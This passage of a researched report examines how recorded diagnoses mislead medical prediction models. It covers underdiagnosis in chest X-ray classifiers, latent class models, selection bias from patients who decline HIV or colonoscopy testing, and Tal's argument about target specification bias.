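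Pulse oximeters were first reported to perform poorly on darker skin nearly 40 years ago, according to a commentary by Michael Lipnick and others cited in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect accuracy, and in January 2025 it published draft guidance for manufacturers. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the draft calls for more study participants and for accuracy data across a range of skin tones. It does not cover wellness and sports devices, which the FDA does not review, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*. In June 2026 the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* still listed the guidance as a draft, and finalizing it would not correct the readings already in patients' records.

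### Labels read from chest X-rays

For many medical images, the label is a person's interpretation of the image, or what software extracted from that person's report. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained some of the best image classifiers of the time on 707,626 chest X-rays from three US hospitals, using labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. The label "no finding" meant that the report mentioned none of the listed diseases.

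Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues defined underdiagnosis as the share of patients with a recorded disease whose X-ray the model classified as "no finding". In the Boston data, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and those with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Groups with more missed disease also tended to have fewer false alarms. The researchers argued that random errors would have raised both rates, so the models must be selectively classifying these patients as healthy. At the National Institutes of Health's research hospital, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates, though few patients were that old.

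Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, replied that the design could not establish that the models underdiagnosed patients. They pointed out that the groups differ in how often an X-ray is clear. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used one cut-off for everyone. Even a model that has learned the signs of disease correctly will tend to give more patients a high "no finding" score in groups where clear X-rays are more common, so it will miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms in those groups.

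Bernhardt and colleagues also objected that the test labels had the same errors as the training labels, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each dataset at random. If radiologists miss a quarter of the disease in one group, a model that detects the missed disease will appear less accurate than one that repeats the radiologists' errors. The objection is sound, but it does not explain the published pattern well. A model that detected missed disease would appear to raise more false alarms, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues mostly found fewer false alarms in the groups with more underdiagnosis. Differences in prevalence are the more convincing alternative explanation.

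The labels also contained many errors of other kinds. When radiologists checked part of the Stanford data, the software's F1 score for "no finding" was 0.76. This score combines the share of clear X-rays that the software identified with the share of its "no finding" labels that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had warned that their labels might contain doctors' biases. They later replied to Bernhardt and colleagues and to a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022).

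Even with correct labels, a model may do worse in one group because the test captures less information about disease in that group. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) notes that breast tissue can obscure parts of a chest X-ray, and cites a study in which models trained only on women still detected some diseases less well in women than in men. Correct labels would let a developer measure the gap in performance, but they would not restore information that the image lacks.

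Later work used better test labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without separate disease labels. On 666 Stanford X-rays that radiologists had labelled directly, the model was about as accurate as three radiologists, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three findings. But the differences between groups in missed disease were larger for the model than for the radiologists.

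This comparison partly answers the objection about biased test labels, because the reference labels no longer came from software reading routine reports. But some groups among the 666 images are small, and the model again used one cut-off for each finding. Yang and colleagues also report P values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which their statistical test could not produce from 666 images. These values probably reflect the 1,000 computer resamples of those images, and they overstate the certainty of the result.

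Training models on radiology reports instead of disease labels did not reliably reduce the gaps. This is unsurprising, because a radiologist who overlooks a disease will also leave it out of the report. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero, which learns from reports, with a conventional classifier. CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on the Boston data, but the conventional classifier generally had smaller gaps on data from other hospitals.

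### When a model can tell the groups apart

A more controlled way to study missed diagnoses is to deliberately add errors to labels that are presumed correct. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, did this with X-rays, skin images and photographs of the back of the eye. They divided the patients in each dataset into two groups by sex, age, race or skin tone, which gave 11 combinations of dataset and group. In one group, they changed a random 25% of the positive labels to negative. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested them all against the original labels.

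They also measured how easily a model could identify a patient's group from the image. The AUC for this task ranged from 0.64 for sex in eye photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. In combinations with an AUC below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that level, accuracy in the mislabelled group fell more as the groups became easier to tell apart, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

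The explanation is that a model's prediction is a weighted average of what it would predict for each group:

P(Ỹ = 1 | X) = P(Ỹ = 1 | X, A = 0) × P(A = 0 | X) + P(Ỹ = 1 | X, A = 1) × P(A = 1 | X).

Suppose that, in each of two groups, 60% of patients with a certain shadow on their X-ray are ill. A quarter of the ill patients in Group 1 are wrongly labelled healthy, and all other labels are correct. Among patients with this shadow, 60% are therefore labelled ill in Group 0 and 45% in Group 1. If the image reveals the group, the model learns these two figures separately. With a cut-off of 50%, it will classify Group 1 patients with the shadow as healthy. If the image contains no information about the group and the groups are equally large, the model learns 52.5% for everyone with the shadow. The correct labels in Group 0 keep the estimate for Group 1 above the cut-off, so the model classifies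 all these patients as ill.

This matches the simplest setting of Chang and colleagues. But the protection is limited because the average could fall below the cut-off if Group 1 were much larger than Group 0. Leaving a patient's recorded sex or race out of an image model's inputs also does little when the image reveals it. Yang and colleagues found that a simple classifier using CheXzero's internal representation of the images could identify women with an AUC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

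The experiment is less conclusive about real missed diagnoses. All the combinations above 0.9 used chest X-rays, and all those below it used other kinds of image, mostly from much smaller datasets. Some of the difference may come from the type of image, or from how hard it is to detect a small loss of accuracy with less data. Jones and Glocker also chose the mislabelled patients at random, whereas real tests tend to miss particular kinds of disease, such as serous cancers under a thin womb lining. A model could learn to label these cases healthy without being able to identify anyone's group.

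### When no reference test is reliable

Few studies can use a reference as good as examining the whole womb. The usual alternative is a biopsy, which is also imperfect. *Office hysteroscopic evaluation of postmenopausal bleeding* cites a meta-analysis in which biopsies failed in 11% of women and produced too little tissue in 31%. Among the women with failed or insufficient samples, 7% had cancer or precancer.

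Latent class models can estimate the accuracy of several tests without treating any of them as correct. They assume that each patient belongs to one of two hidden classes, ill or healthy, and look for the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that best explain how often the tests agree. With three tests, the share of patients who test positive on all of them is

p × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃),

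where Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Similar equations hold for the other patterns of results. Three tests have eight possible patterns, and because their shares add up to 100%, the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence. The equations can then be solved if every test does better than chance.

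Two tests are too few in a single group, because they give three numbers for five unknowns. Hui and Walter's well-known 1980 method combines two groups with different prevalences, which gives six numbers for six unknowns if each test is equally accurate in both groups. Anyone who suspects that a test works less well in one group cannot assume equal accuracy, and needs at least three tests in each group.

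Multiplying the sensitivities also assumes that the tests make mistakes independently. If one test misses an ill patient, the others must be no more likely to miss the same patient. Three radiologists reading the same X-ray would violate this assumption if breast tissue hid the disease from all of them.

Suppose 10% of a group is ill, the three radiologists all detect the same 60% of ill patients, and none gives a false positive. Then 6% of patients are positive on all three readings and 94% are negative on all three. A latent class model will estimate that the prevalence is 6% and that every radiologist is perfectly accurate. In another group with 10% prevalence, where each radiologist misses different patients, the same model can estimate the prevalence correctly. The estimates would then differ between the groups even though the prevalence is the same.

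Researchers cannot detect this mistake from the data of three tests, because those data provide seven numbers, just enough to estimate seven unknowns. Allowing for shared errors adds more unknowns, so researchers need further tests or outside knowledge of how the tests fail. Tests that work in different ways, such as a scan and a blood test, are less likely to fail together, but they may not detect quite the same disease. The hidden class is then whatever the tests tend to agree on, and doctors may disagree about whether that is the disease worth finding.

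## Patients who decline tests

Whether a patient is tested depends on the patient as well as the doctor. Some patients decline the test, some agree but never attend, and some stop partway through a series of appointments. Records often store all of these patients as "not tested", together with those who were never offered a test. In the notation of Chang and colleagues, T = 0 for all of them.

An emergency department in Oakland, California, counted each step separately when it changed how it offered HIV tests. For six months, staff asked patients whether they wanted a test (opt-in). For the next six, they told patients that a test might follow unless they signed a box to refuse (opt-out). White, Scribner and colleagues (2012), in *A Comparison of Patient Satisfaction*, give the figures:

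| | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Offered a test | 27.9% | 75.8% |
| Accepted, of those offered | 62.7% | 30.9% |
| Completed it, of those who accepted | 99.8% | 74.6% |
| Tested, of all potentially eligible patients | 17.4% | 17.5% |

Of the untested patients, 87% in the first period had never been offered a test, while 63% in the second had refused one. A developer who had only the last row would see no difference between the two periods.

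### Why refusers may be healthier or sicker

People may decline a test because they feel well and see no point in it, which would make refusers healthier than average. They may also decline because they fear the result or already know it, which would make refusers sicker. Cost and distrust could have either effect. *Studies of prevalence*, a review of survey methods, concludes that the direction of the bias is often unpredictable because surveys seldom ask people why they did or didn't take part.

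The reasons patients give for declining a test do not reliably predict their diagnosis. For *The Prevalence of Undiagnosed HIV Infection in Those Who Decline HIV Screening* (2011), Czarnogorski, Brown and colleagues tested leftover blood from 600 emergency patients at a hospital in Washington, DC, who had declined an HIV test and were not known to have the virus. About half had said they were not at risk, and only 2.3% had said they were afraid of the result. But 12 of the 600 (2.0%) tested positive, compared with 35 of the 4,845 patients (0.7%) who accepted a test. At least four of the 12 had said they were not at risk.

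The true gap may be smaller. The hospital confirmed positive results with a second test only for patients who accepted testing. All the refusers in the study had blood drawn for other reasons, so they may also have been sicker than the patients they were compared with.

In Edinburgh, Gerrard, Coxon and colleagues (2024) found a smaller difference for bowel cancer in *Colorectal cancer prevalence in faecal immunochemical test non-returners*. They followed 7,345 patients with worrying symptoms to whom the clinic had posted a test for blood in the stool. The clinic planned further investigation whether or not patients returned the test, and 11.9% did not. It found cancer in 3.8% of non-returners and 3.2% of returners, a difference that chance could explain. Labelling non-returners as healthy would still have missed 33 of the 237 cancers. These 33 patients were younger and lived in poorer areas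 than the other patients with cancer.

### How an interviewer can reveal who refuses

Household HIV surveys record when people refuse testing, so researchers have used them to develop methods for estimating infection among refusers. The simplest method assumes that refusers have the same risk as tested people with the same recorded features, such as age, education and region.

A selection model does not make this assumption. It estimates one equation for consent, another for infection, and the correlation, ρ (rho), between the unrecorded influences on consent and those on infection. If ρ is zero, people who refuse the test are as likely to be infected as people with the same recorded features who took it. If ρ is negative, infected people consent less often than their recorded features would predict.

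Nobody observes infection among refusers, so estimating ρ reliably requires an instrument, a variable that affects consent but has no other connection with infection. McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues (2015) used the interviewer's identity as the instrument in *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates*. Some interviewers are better than others at persuading people to take a test, but an interviewer cannot change whether someone already has HIV.

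In an invented example, a survey randomly assigns 1,000 people to each of two interviewers.

| | Interviewer 1 | Interviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who take the test | 800 | 900 |
| Positive results | 80 | 110 |
| Positive results, as a share of tests | 10% | 12.2% |

1. Because the assignment is random, about the same number of people should be infected in each group.
2. Interviewer 2 tests 100 more people and finds 30 more infections, so about 30% of the people who needed more persuasion are infected.
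3. If the remaining refusers are also 30% infected, there are 60 undetected infections in the first group and 30 in the second.
4. Both groups then have 140 infections, a prevalence of 14%. Assuming that refusers resemble the people who took the test would give about 11%.

The calculation in the second step is

(difference in positive results per person assigned) ÷ (difference in the share tested) = (11% − 8%) ÷ (90% − 80%) = 30%.

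In *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025) call this a single-arm Wald ratio. The ratio equals the prevalence among all refusers if changing the interviewer multiplies everyone's chance of refusing by the same factor, for example if interviewer 2 halves it.

That condition rules out people who would refuse any interviewer. If Interviewer 2's 100 refusers would all do so, the survey contains no information about them, and the true prevalence could be anywhere from 11% to 21%. McGovern and colleagues assume instead that the unrecorded influences on consent and infection follow a joint bell curve.

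### What the surveys found

*Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* (Palma, Marra and colleagues, 2022) applied selection models to surveys of 142,706 people in seven African countries. The table combines some of its results with those of McGovern and colleagues for Zambia and Ghana. The selection model column includes 95% confidence intervals.

| | Took the test | Prevalence among those tested | Others assumed to be similar | Selection model |
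|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia, men, 2007 | 72% | 12.1% | 12.3% | 16.3% (11.0–18.4%) |
| Ghana, men, 2003 | 80% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% (1.2–1.6%) |
| Tanzania, men, 2016–17 | 84% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 7.9% (6.0–10.6%) |
| Malawi, men, 2015–16 | 70% | 8.2% | 8.9% | 9.2% (7.1–13.0%) |
| Lesotho, men, 2016–17 | 77% | 19.7% | 19.3% | 24.3% (22.6–26.6%) |

The countries where the most people went untested did not have the largest corrections. Tanzania's estimate doubled, while Malawi's hardly changed. Based on the model, infected men in Ghana seemed slightly more willing to take the test.

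Zambia's interval includes 12.3%, so the data are compatible with no bias. An earlier version of the model gave 20.1%, with a much narrower interval that did not account for the uncertainty about ρ. Clark and Houle (2014) reproduced the 20.1% in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, which confirms the arithmetic, but they used the same instrument.

Clark and Houle also describe a check that needs no selection model. The share of men in Lesotho who took the test rose from 71% in the 2004 survey to 88% in the 2009 survey, but measured prevalence stayed at 19%. If the men who refused in 2004 had been much more likely to have HIV, measured prevalence should have risen, unless HIV became less common between the surveys. This gives some reason to doubt the five-point correction for Lesotho in the later survey, although the men who refused in 2009 may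 have differed from those who refused in 2004.

### Objections to the instrument

The method fails if interviewers who get consent more often also visit people with a different risk of HIV. Suppose Interviewer 2 in the example worked in a town where HIV was more common. Some of the 30 extra infections would then be due to the town, and the estimate for refusers would be too high. The Zambian survey assigned interviewers to particular regions and tended to match them to people by sex and language, so McGovern and colleagues had to adjust for these features.

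Palma and colleagues call the assumption "conceptually untestable". They adjusted for language and region, but supervisors may also have sent their best interviewers to difficult areas without recording it. They recommend assigning interviewers at random in future.

A survey in Mochudi, Botswana, assigned interviewers to people at random. Zhang and colleagues used the interviewers' age, sex and experience as instruments, and estimated that 38.4% of people without a test result had HIV, compared with 21.4% of those with one. Their overall estimate was 24.7%, with an interval of 18.6% to 30.8%. That is a margin of about six percentage points, but the intervals for the two groups imply a margin of about two, so at least one of the intervals is probably wrong. *On Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonignorable Missing Data Using Instrumental Variables* (2023) analyses the same survey with another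 method and also suggests that infected people took part less often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Random assignment doesn't establish the form of the relationship between consent and infection. Palma and colleagues tried 19 mathematical forms for it. For Tanzanian men, some gave an HIV prevalence of 4% to 5% and others 6% to 8%. The forms that gave the higher estimates fitted the data better, but the data contain no test results from people who refused. The chosen model implies that about a third of the men who did not take part had HIV, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that it is wrong.

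A second instrument can provide a partial check. In rural South Africa, where 55% of women refused an HIV test in 2010, interviewers gave some households a food voucher, which raised participation by about 25 percentage points. McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018), in *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, estimated that 37% of women had HIV using interviewers as the instrument and 39% using the voucher. The estimate was 28% if women who refused were assumed to resemble comparable women who took the test. The agreement between the two instruments is encouraging, but the vouchers were not given out at random, and both estimates use the same mathematical form. Without any of these assumptions, the data show only that prevalence was between 12% and 68%.

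### Colonoscopy after a positive stool test

Clinical records usually contain less information about refusal than these surveys. People with an abnormal stool test need a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, to find out whether they have cancer. *Barriers to Timely Colonoscopy Completion Following Abnormal Fecal Immunochemical Test Results* (Avilez, Wong and colleagues, 2026) followed 728 such patients in a US health system that mainly serves people on low incomes. Doctors referred 65% of them for a colonoscopy, the clinic scheduled one for 66% of those referred, and 84% of those scheduled completed it within six months, which was 36% of all 728 patients.

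Researchers read the notes of 222 patients who had not had a colonoscopy within six months. Only 20% had declined. Staff had been unable to reach 19%, and 16% had no reason recorded. Another 15% had the colonoscopy after six months. A developer who assumed all 222 had declined would be wrong about most of them.

Rates differ between groups, but not in the same way everywhere:

- In a regional US health system, 61.8% of patients with household incomes below $50,000 had a colonoscopy after a positive stool DNA test, compared with 73.5% of those with incomes of $50,000 to $75,000, according to *Real-World Adherence and Follow-Up Colonoscopy After Multitarget Stool DNA Screening*.
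- In California's public hospitals, uninsured patients were 47% more likely than privately insured patients to miss the colonoscopy, while Asian and Hispanic patients were about 10% less likely than White patients to miss it, *Extent of Follow-Up on Abnormal Cancer Screening* reports.
- In an organised programme with more than a million members, between 80.4% and 82.9% of people in nearly every racial and ethnic group had one within 180 days. The exception was Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander members, at 72.9%. These figures come from *Colorectal Cancer Screening After Sequential Outreach Components in a Demographically Diverse Cohort*.

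### Informed refusal and barriers

Patients who make an informed refusal know what the test could find and still don't want it. Other patients miss a test because nobody told them they needed it, or because they could not pay or travel. In *Patients without colonoscopic follow-up after abnormal fecal immunochemical tests*, researchers interviewed 53 people who had not had the colonoscopy. Fourteen had not known their stool test was abnormal, and 12 said their doctor had never recommended a colonoscopy. Five gave fear or anxiety as the main reason.

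If practical help increases attendance, barriers probably caused some of the missed tests. *Mailed Outreach and Patient Navigation for Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a randomised trial among rural patients with public insurance, tested such help. Within six months, 43.3% of patients who needed a colonoscopy had one in the clinics offering help, compared with 15.4% in the other clinics. However, only 34 patients needed a colonoscopy, and by 12 months the difference was no longer statistically significant.

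Some refusals are hard to classify. *Assessing the Feasibility of Community-Based Colorectal Cancer Screening in Pune, India* reports that 32 of 39 people who missed a colonoscopy said they had no symptoms and were afraid of the procedure. Screening is meant for people without symptoms, so some of them may have misunderstood its purpose. A note that reads "patient declined" would not distinguish them from people who had weighed the risks and decided against a colonoscopy.

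### What a model should do with refusals

*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) lists refusal among the reasons recorded diagnoses differ from what doctors want to predict. The result a patient would have had without refusing the test is usually well defined, and the Washington researchers measured such results in leftover blood. But a model that predicts this result may recommend a test to someone who will decline it again, in which case no disease will be found.

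A developer can treat refusals in three ways:

| | What the model predicts | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Count the result as missing | The patient's risk of disease | Whom to offer a test, and what to tell them about their risk |
| Predict acceptance separately | The risk of disease and the chance of completing the test | How many appointments to plan, and who may need help to attend |
| Leave refusal inside the target | The chance of a recorded diagnosis | How many diagnoses to expect if nothing changes |

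Ranking patients by their risk of disease can give a different order from ranking them by the chance that offering a test will find disease. Suppose one patient has a 20% risk of disease and a 30% chance of accepting a test, and another has a 10% risk and a 90% chance of accepting. With a perfect test, an offer has a 6% chance of finding disease in the first patient and a 9% chance in the second. A clinic that uses the second ranking will choose the second patient, although the first is twice as likely to be ill. If the first patient is unlikely to accept because of barriers to testing, the clinic will be withholding tests from the people it has already served badly.

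Predicting risk and acceptance separately avoids this, because the clinic can offer the test according to risk and use the chance of acceptance to decide who gets a phone call or transport. Models of attendance already exist. *Improving intervention design to promote cervical cancer screening among hard-to-reach women* reports one for screening in Bogotá, which had an AUC of 0.71 using data on patients and appointments, and 0.79 when researchers added a survey of patients' beliefs. In *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu found that the 20% of appointments with the highest predicted risk of being missed included about 60% of the missed appointments at a joint replacement clinic. They want clinics to use such predictions to increase support, not to restrict access.

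These models predict attendance but not disease. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) comes closer to combining the two. It estimates risk when patients drop out at several stages and the outcome is known only for those who reach the last. But in its hospital example, patients move to the next stage when a clinician judges their risk high enough, so the stages represent referral, not consent. Adding consent would require records of each offer, the patient's answer and whether the patient attended, like those the Oakland department kept.

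Records that distinguish missed tests from informed refusals would also help once the model is in use. Staff could contact a patient who had agreed to a test but missed it, and stop offering the test to a patient who had knowingly refused it, unless that patient's risk changed or the patient asked about it again.

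## The argument for predicting the diagnosis under timely and accurate testing

A doctor who uses a model to decide whom to test wants to know who is likely to be ill. A model trained on records gives the chance that a patient will have a recorded diagnosis, which also depends on referral, refusal and the quality of the test. Tal, a philosopher at McGill University in Montreal, argues that the model should instead predict the diagnosis a patient would receive if everyone with the same symptoms had timely and accurate testing. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

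1. A doctor deciding whether to order a test wants to know the patient's risk of disease, whether or not anyone will ever diagnose it.
2. Recorded diagnoses depend on the testing process as well as on that risk, and the process differs between kinds of patient.
3. Developers measure accuracy by how well a model's predictions match the recorded diagnoses.
4. A model can therefore appear accurate while being wrong about what the doctor wants to know.

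Matching predictions to labels is simple, because a developer can do it without knowing anything about the disease. But it makes a model look more accurate than it is for the doctor's purpose. Tal uses the term "target specification bias" for the mismatch between what the labels are meant to record and what the people making decisions want predicted.

### Pneumonia and skin cancer

The main example comes from the mid-1990s, when Carnegie Mellon graduate student Rich Caruana and his colleagues were building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Caruana's neural network predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.86. Another program, which produced readable rules from the same data, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors suggested this was probably because hospitals often sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where aggressive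 treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the predictions to allocate beds would have given asthmatics low priority and withheld the care that had lowered their death rate.

There is no sign that anyone miscounted the deaths, and the model accurately predicted who died. But doctors needed to know who would be in danger if all patients received the same care. Tal quotes Jessica Paulus and David Kent, who wrote in 2020 that "observed mortality is an imperfect proxy for mortality under ideal care". They were discussing models of medical futility, which estimate whether treatment can still help a patient.

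More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the low death rate among asthmatics, because it was real. Tal writes in a summary of the paper that this kind of bias tends to grow as data improve. Making the model readable would not have removed the bias either, although the team noticed it because the rules were readable.

The skin cancer example is more directly about recorded diagnoses. Developers of screening models take their labels from biopsies, which are reliable. But Black patients in the United States typically receive their diagnosis at a later stage, so the data may contain too few of their early cancers. Tal argues that doctors want to know what diagnosis a patient would have received if diagnosis had been equally reliable for Black and White patients. The evidence cited for the delay is narrow, since it comes from a study of mycosis fungoides, a rare lymphoma of the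 skin. The example also resembles the familiar problem of a dataset that underrepresents some patients, so the pneumonia example better supports the case for a separate kind of bias.

### From the target to the recorded data

Tal describes a chain that runs from what decision makers want to know down to what the dataset contains, with a different kind of error at each link. For the pneumonia model, the chain looks like this:

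| | In the pneumonia model | How it can differ from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Whether the patient would have died if all patients had received the same care | |
| Intended label | Whether the patient died | Target specification bias: asthmatics received better care |
| Actual label | Whether the hospital knew of a death | Label bias: for example, the hospital misses deaths at home |
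| Recorded data | The entry in the dataset | Data acquisition error: for example, a clerk enters the wrong code |

Better record-keeping can reduce data acquisition error, and better evidence about what happened to patients can reduce label bias, but neither changes the care asthmatics received. To estimate their risk under equal care, a developer has to make assumptions about how care affected their survival and test those assumptions where possible.

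The model for this kind of estimate is metrology, the science of measurement. By international definition, a second is 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in a caesium-133 atom. The definition assumes an atom undisturbed by gravity, magnetic fields, heat or other atoms, which no laboratory can provide. More than a dozen atomic clocks around the world come close, but conditions differ between laboratories, so the clocks tick at slightly different rates. Metrologists treat none of them as perfectly accurate and estimate how far each departs from the ideal. When they calibrate a less accurate clock against one of these, they account for the better clock's error and uncertainty.

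One way they estimate the error is to change the density of caesium atoms in the clock and calculate what the frequency would be at zero density. The invented HIV survey in the previous section allows a similar calculation. The interviewer who tested more people found more infections, and a straight line through the two interviewers' results reaches 14% at full testing.

The line is much less trustworthy for people than for atoms. Metrologists know from well-tested physics how density affects frequency, and they can change the density whenever they like. Health services seldom vary their testing rates on purpose, and people who would refuse every interviewer may differ from those a skilled interviewer can persuade. Tal acknowledges other differences, including that a prediction model represents the data and not the process that produced them. The analogy is a good argument for judging models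 against a definition that no dataset satisfies, but it gives little reason to expect that medicine can estimate the remaining error as precisely as physics can.

### Label bias under another name?

Other researchers describe similar problems without using Tal's term. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* defines label bias as using a biased proxy in place of the "ideal prediction target". Its example is an algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' future care as a substitute for their need for care. Because Black patients typically had lower costs, the algorithm underestimated their needs.

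Tal replies that cost and need are different kinds of thing, so a developer can look for a better proxy for need. But target specification bias can occur even when the label and the target are the same kind of thing, such as death under actual care and death under equal care. In that case there is no better label to collect, which answers the objection for pneumonia.

For diagnosis, whether an error is label bias or target specification bias depends on what the developer meant the label to record. Suppose a woman has diabetes, nobody has tested her, and her label is 0. If the label is meant to show whether she has diabetes, it is wrong, and the error is label bias. If it is meant to show whether she has a diagnosis, it is correct, and the error is target specification bias. Tal is not entirely consistent about this. The paper gives a test that misses a disease as an example of label bias,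 but it also lists differences in sensitivity among the reasons actual diagnoses differ from what doctors want predicted. Adebamowo and colleagues, writing three years later, count it as a failure in how labels are generated when untested patients are labelled healthy.

The objection is therefore partly right, and for undertesting the name matters little. It is still useful to ask what the labels record, what they are meant to record, and how that differs from what the user wants to know. Tal thinks developers seldom ask the last question.

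*Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025), a review of ten articles on decision tools that used the text of health records, gives some support for that view. The researchers worked out an "ideal target variable" from each tool's clinical goal and compared it with what the model predicted. Where the two did not match, the developers had chosen their target because of the data they could get. They had justified continuing by citing other goals, and had not stated the resulting limits clearly. The researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the older term for whether a measure captures the intended concept. Ten articles are too few to show how common the problem is, and the researchers sometimes had to infer the ideal target because an article did not state one.

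### A target that is missing from the data

Nobody can directly calculate a model's accuracy against a target that the records do not contain. Tal replies that most things people want to predict are latent, meaning they must be inferred from something else, and that developers who use recorded diagnoses also make an inference. They assume that untested patients are healthy, or at least that the error from treating them as healthy does not matter.

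A harder problem is that the alternative assumptions may be no better. In *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, Grote and Buchholz offer what they call a modest defence of ordinary prediction. Writing about public health policy in general, they argue that methods for estimating cause and effect often need overly strong assumptions, such as that nothing unrecorded influences both the decision and the outcome. For diagnosis, that would mean doctors never act on signs of disease that they leave out of the record. With enough data, computing power and expertise, a developer can train a good predictive model in weeks, but as of 2025 or earlier, many of the methods meant to make such models causal were still theoretical and had no applications in public health.

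Zezulka and Genin respond in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025) that ordinary forecasts suit some decisions. A weather forecast helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella, and carrying one does not change the weather. But when a prediction affects who receives care, a forecast of what usually happens can mislead, as it did for asthmatics. Zezulka and Genin leave open how often this happens.

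A predicted diagnosis is easier to check than a prediction of how a pneumonia patient who went to intensive care would have fared at home, which nobody can observe. If a patient has diabetes today, a blood test can usually detect it, even if no doctor had planned to order one. Researchers can therefore test a sample of people and compare a model's predictions with the results. Tal's claim that labels reflecting what decision makers want are unattainable even with the best data is too pessimistic for diseases that a good test can find now, but closer to the truth for diagnoses that somebody should have made years ago.

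### Users who want the recorded diagnosis

The first premise concerns doctors who are deciding on a test. A manager planning next year's diabetes clinics needs to know how many people will have a recorded diagnosis. In the two-group example from the start of this report, 2,000 people are ill but only 928 have a recorded diagnosis. If testing stays the same, a manager who hired for 2,000 patients would have more than twice the staff needed. An insurer estimating next year's bills would also want the lower number.

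Tal says only that decision makers "typically" want to know about circumstances other than the actual ones, so these users do not refute the argument. But Tal goes further by contrasting retail recommendations, where matching the labels may be enough, with medical decisions, where it is not. Staffing a clinic is a decision about medical care, yet the recorded diagnosis is the right target for it. Zezulka and Genin make a better distinction. They call forecasts that assume everyone will proceed as usual "the natural idiom of gamblers and insurers", and object to them only when the user is choosing whether to proceed as usual.

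If the same manager uses the forecast of 928 to decide how many blood tests to fund, the forecast affects the outcome it predicts by helping to keep testing, and therefore diagnoses, at the old level.

### Which circumstances to hold equal

Tal's pneumonia target is the risk of death with "all other things being equal", but the phrase doesn't specify which things are equal or what they are equal to. Zezulka and Genin discuss Tal's example and say that his suggestion "misfires". A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the risk if the patient goes home, which can be quite different from the risk under ideal care.

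Let H be 1 if the hospital admits the patient and 0 if not. M₁ is whether the patient would die if admitted, and M₀ is whether the patient would die at home. The recorded outcome is then

M = M₁ × H + M₀ × (1 − H).

Only one of the two outcomes ever enters the record for each patient, and past practice determines which. The following numbers are invented:

| | Risk of death at home | Risk of death in intensive care | Usual care in the past | Risk a model learns |
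|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 15% | 4% | Intensive care | 4% |
| Without asthma | 8% | 5% | Home | 8% |

The model ranks asthmatics as the safer group. If ideal care means intensive care for everyone, predicting death under ideal care does not correct the ranking, because asthmatics would have a 4% risk and other patients 5%. Predicting death at home does correct it, because asthmatics would have a 15% risk and other patients 8%. Comparing each group's risk at home with its risk under intensive care also shows that intensive care would help asthmatics more, lowering their risk by 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for other patients.

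This is a sound correction to the emphasis on ideal care, though Tal also mentions comparing a patient's outcomes under several treatments, or under none. The correction applies less to diagnosis, because ordering a blood test does not change whether the patient has diabetes that day. The doctor needs only one estimate of disease, whatever the decision. Predictions over several years require two estimates, because an early test can lead to treatment that prevents the disease. Judging whether a diagnosis would benefit the patient also requires two.

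There is still no neutral way to choose what to hold equal. Tal accepts this, and notes that it would make little sense to allocate care to children with asthma according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults. Developers and decision makers have to state what should stay equal, and then investigate how the actual circumstances differ. If patients, doctors, managers and insurers want different things held equal, Tal recommends consulting all of them. They may still disagree, and a developer may then have to report more than one prediction.

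Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that all reference data involve choices of this kind. In one of their examples, a model sorted images of the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When researchers merged the types into five and trained a new model, accuracy rose to 92%. Which set of labels is better depends on whether the people choosing a landing site need the finer distinctions. An accuracy figure for a diagnostic model also means little until the developer has said what counts as the correct diagnosis.

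### Accuracy and fairness

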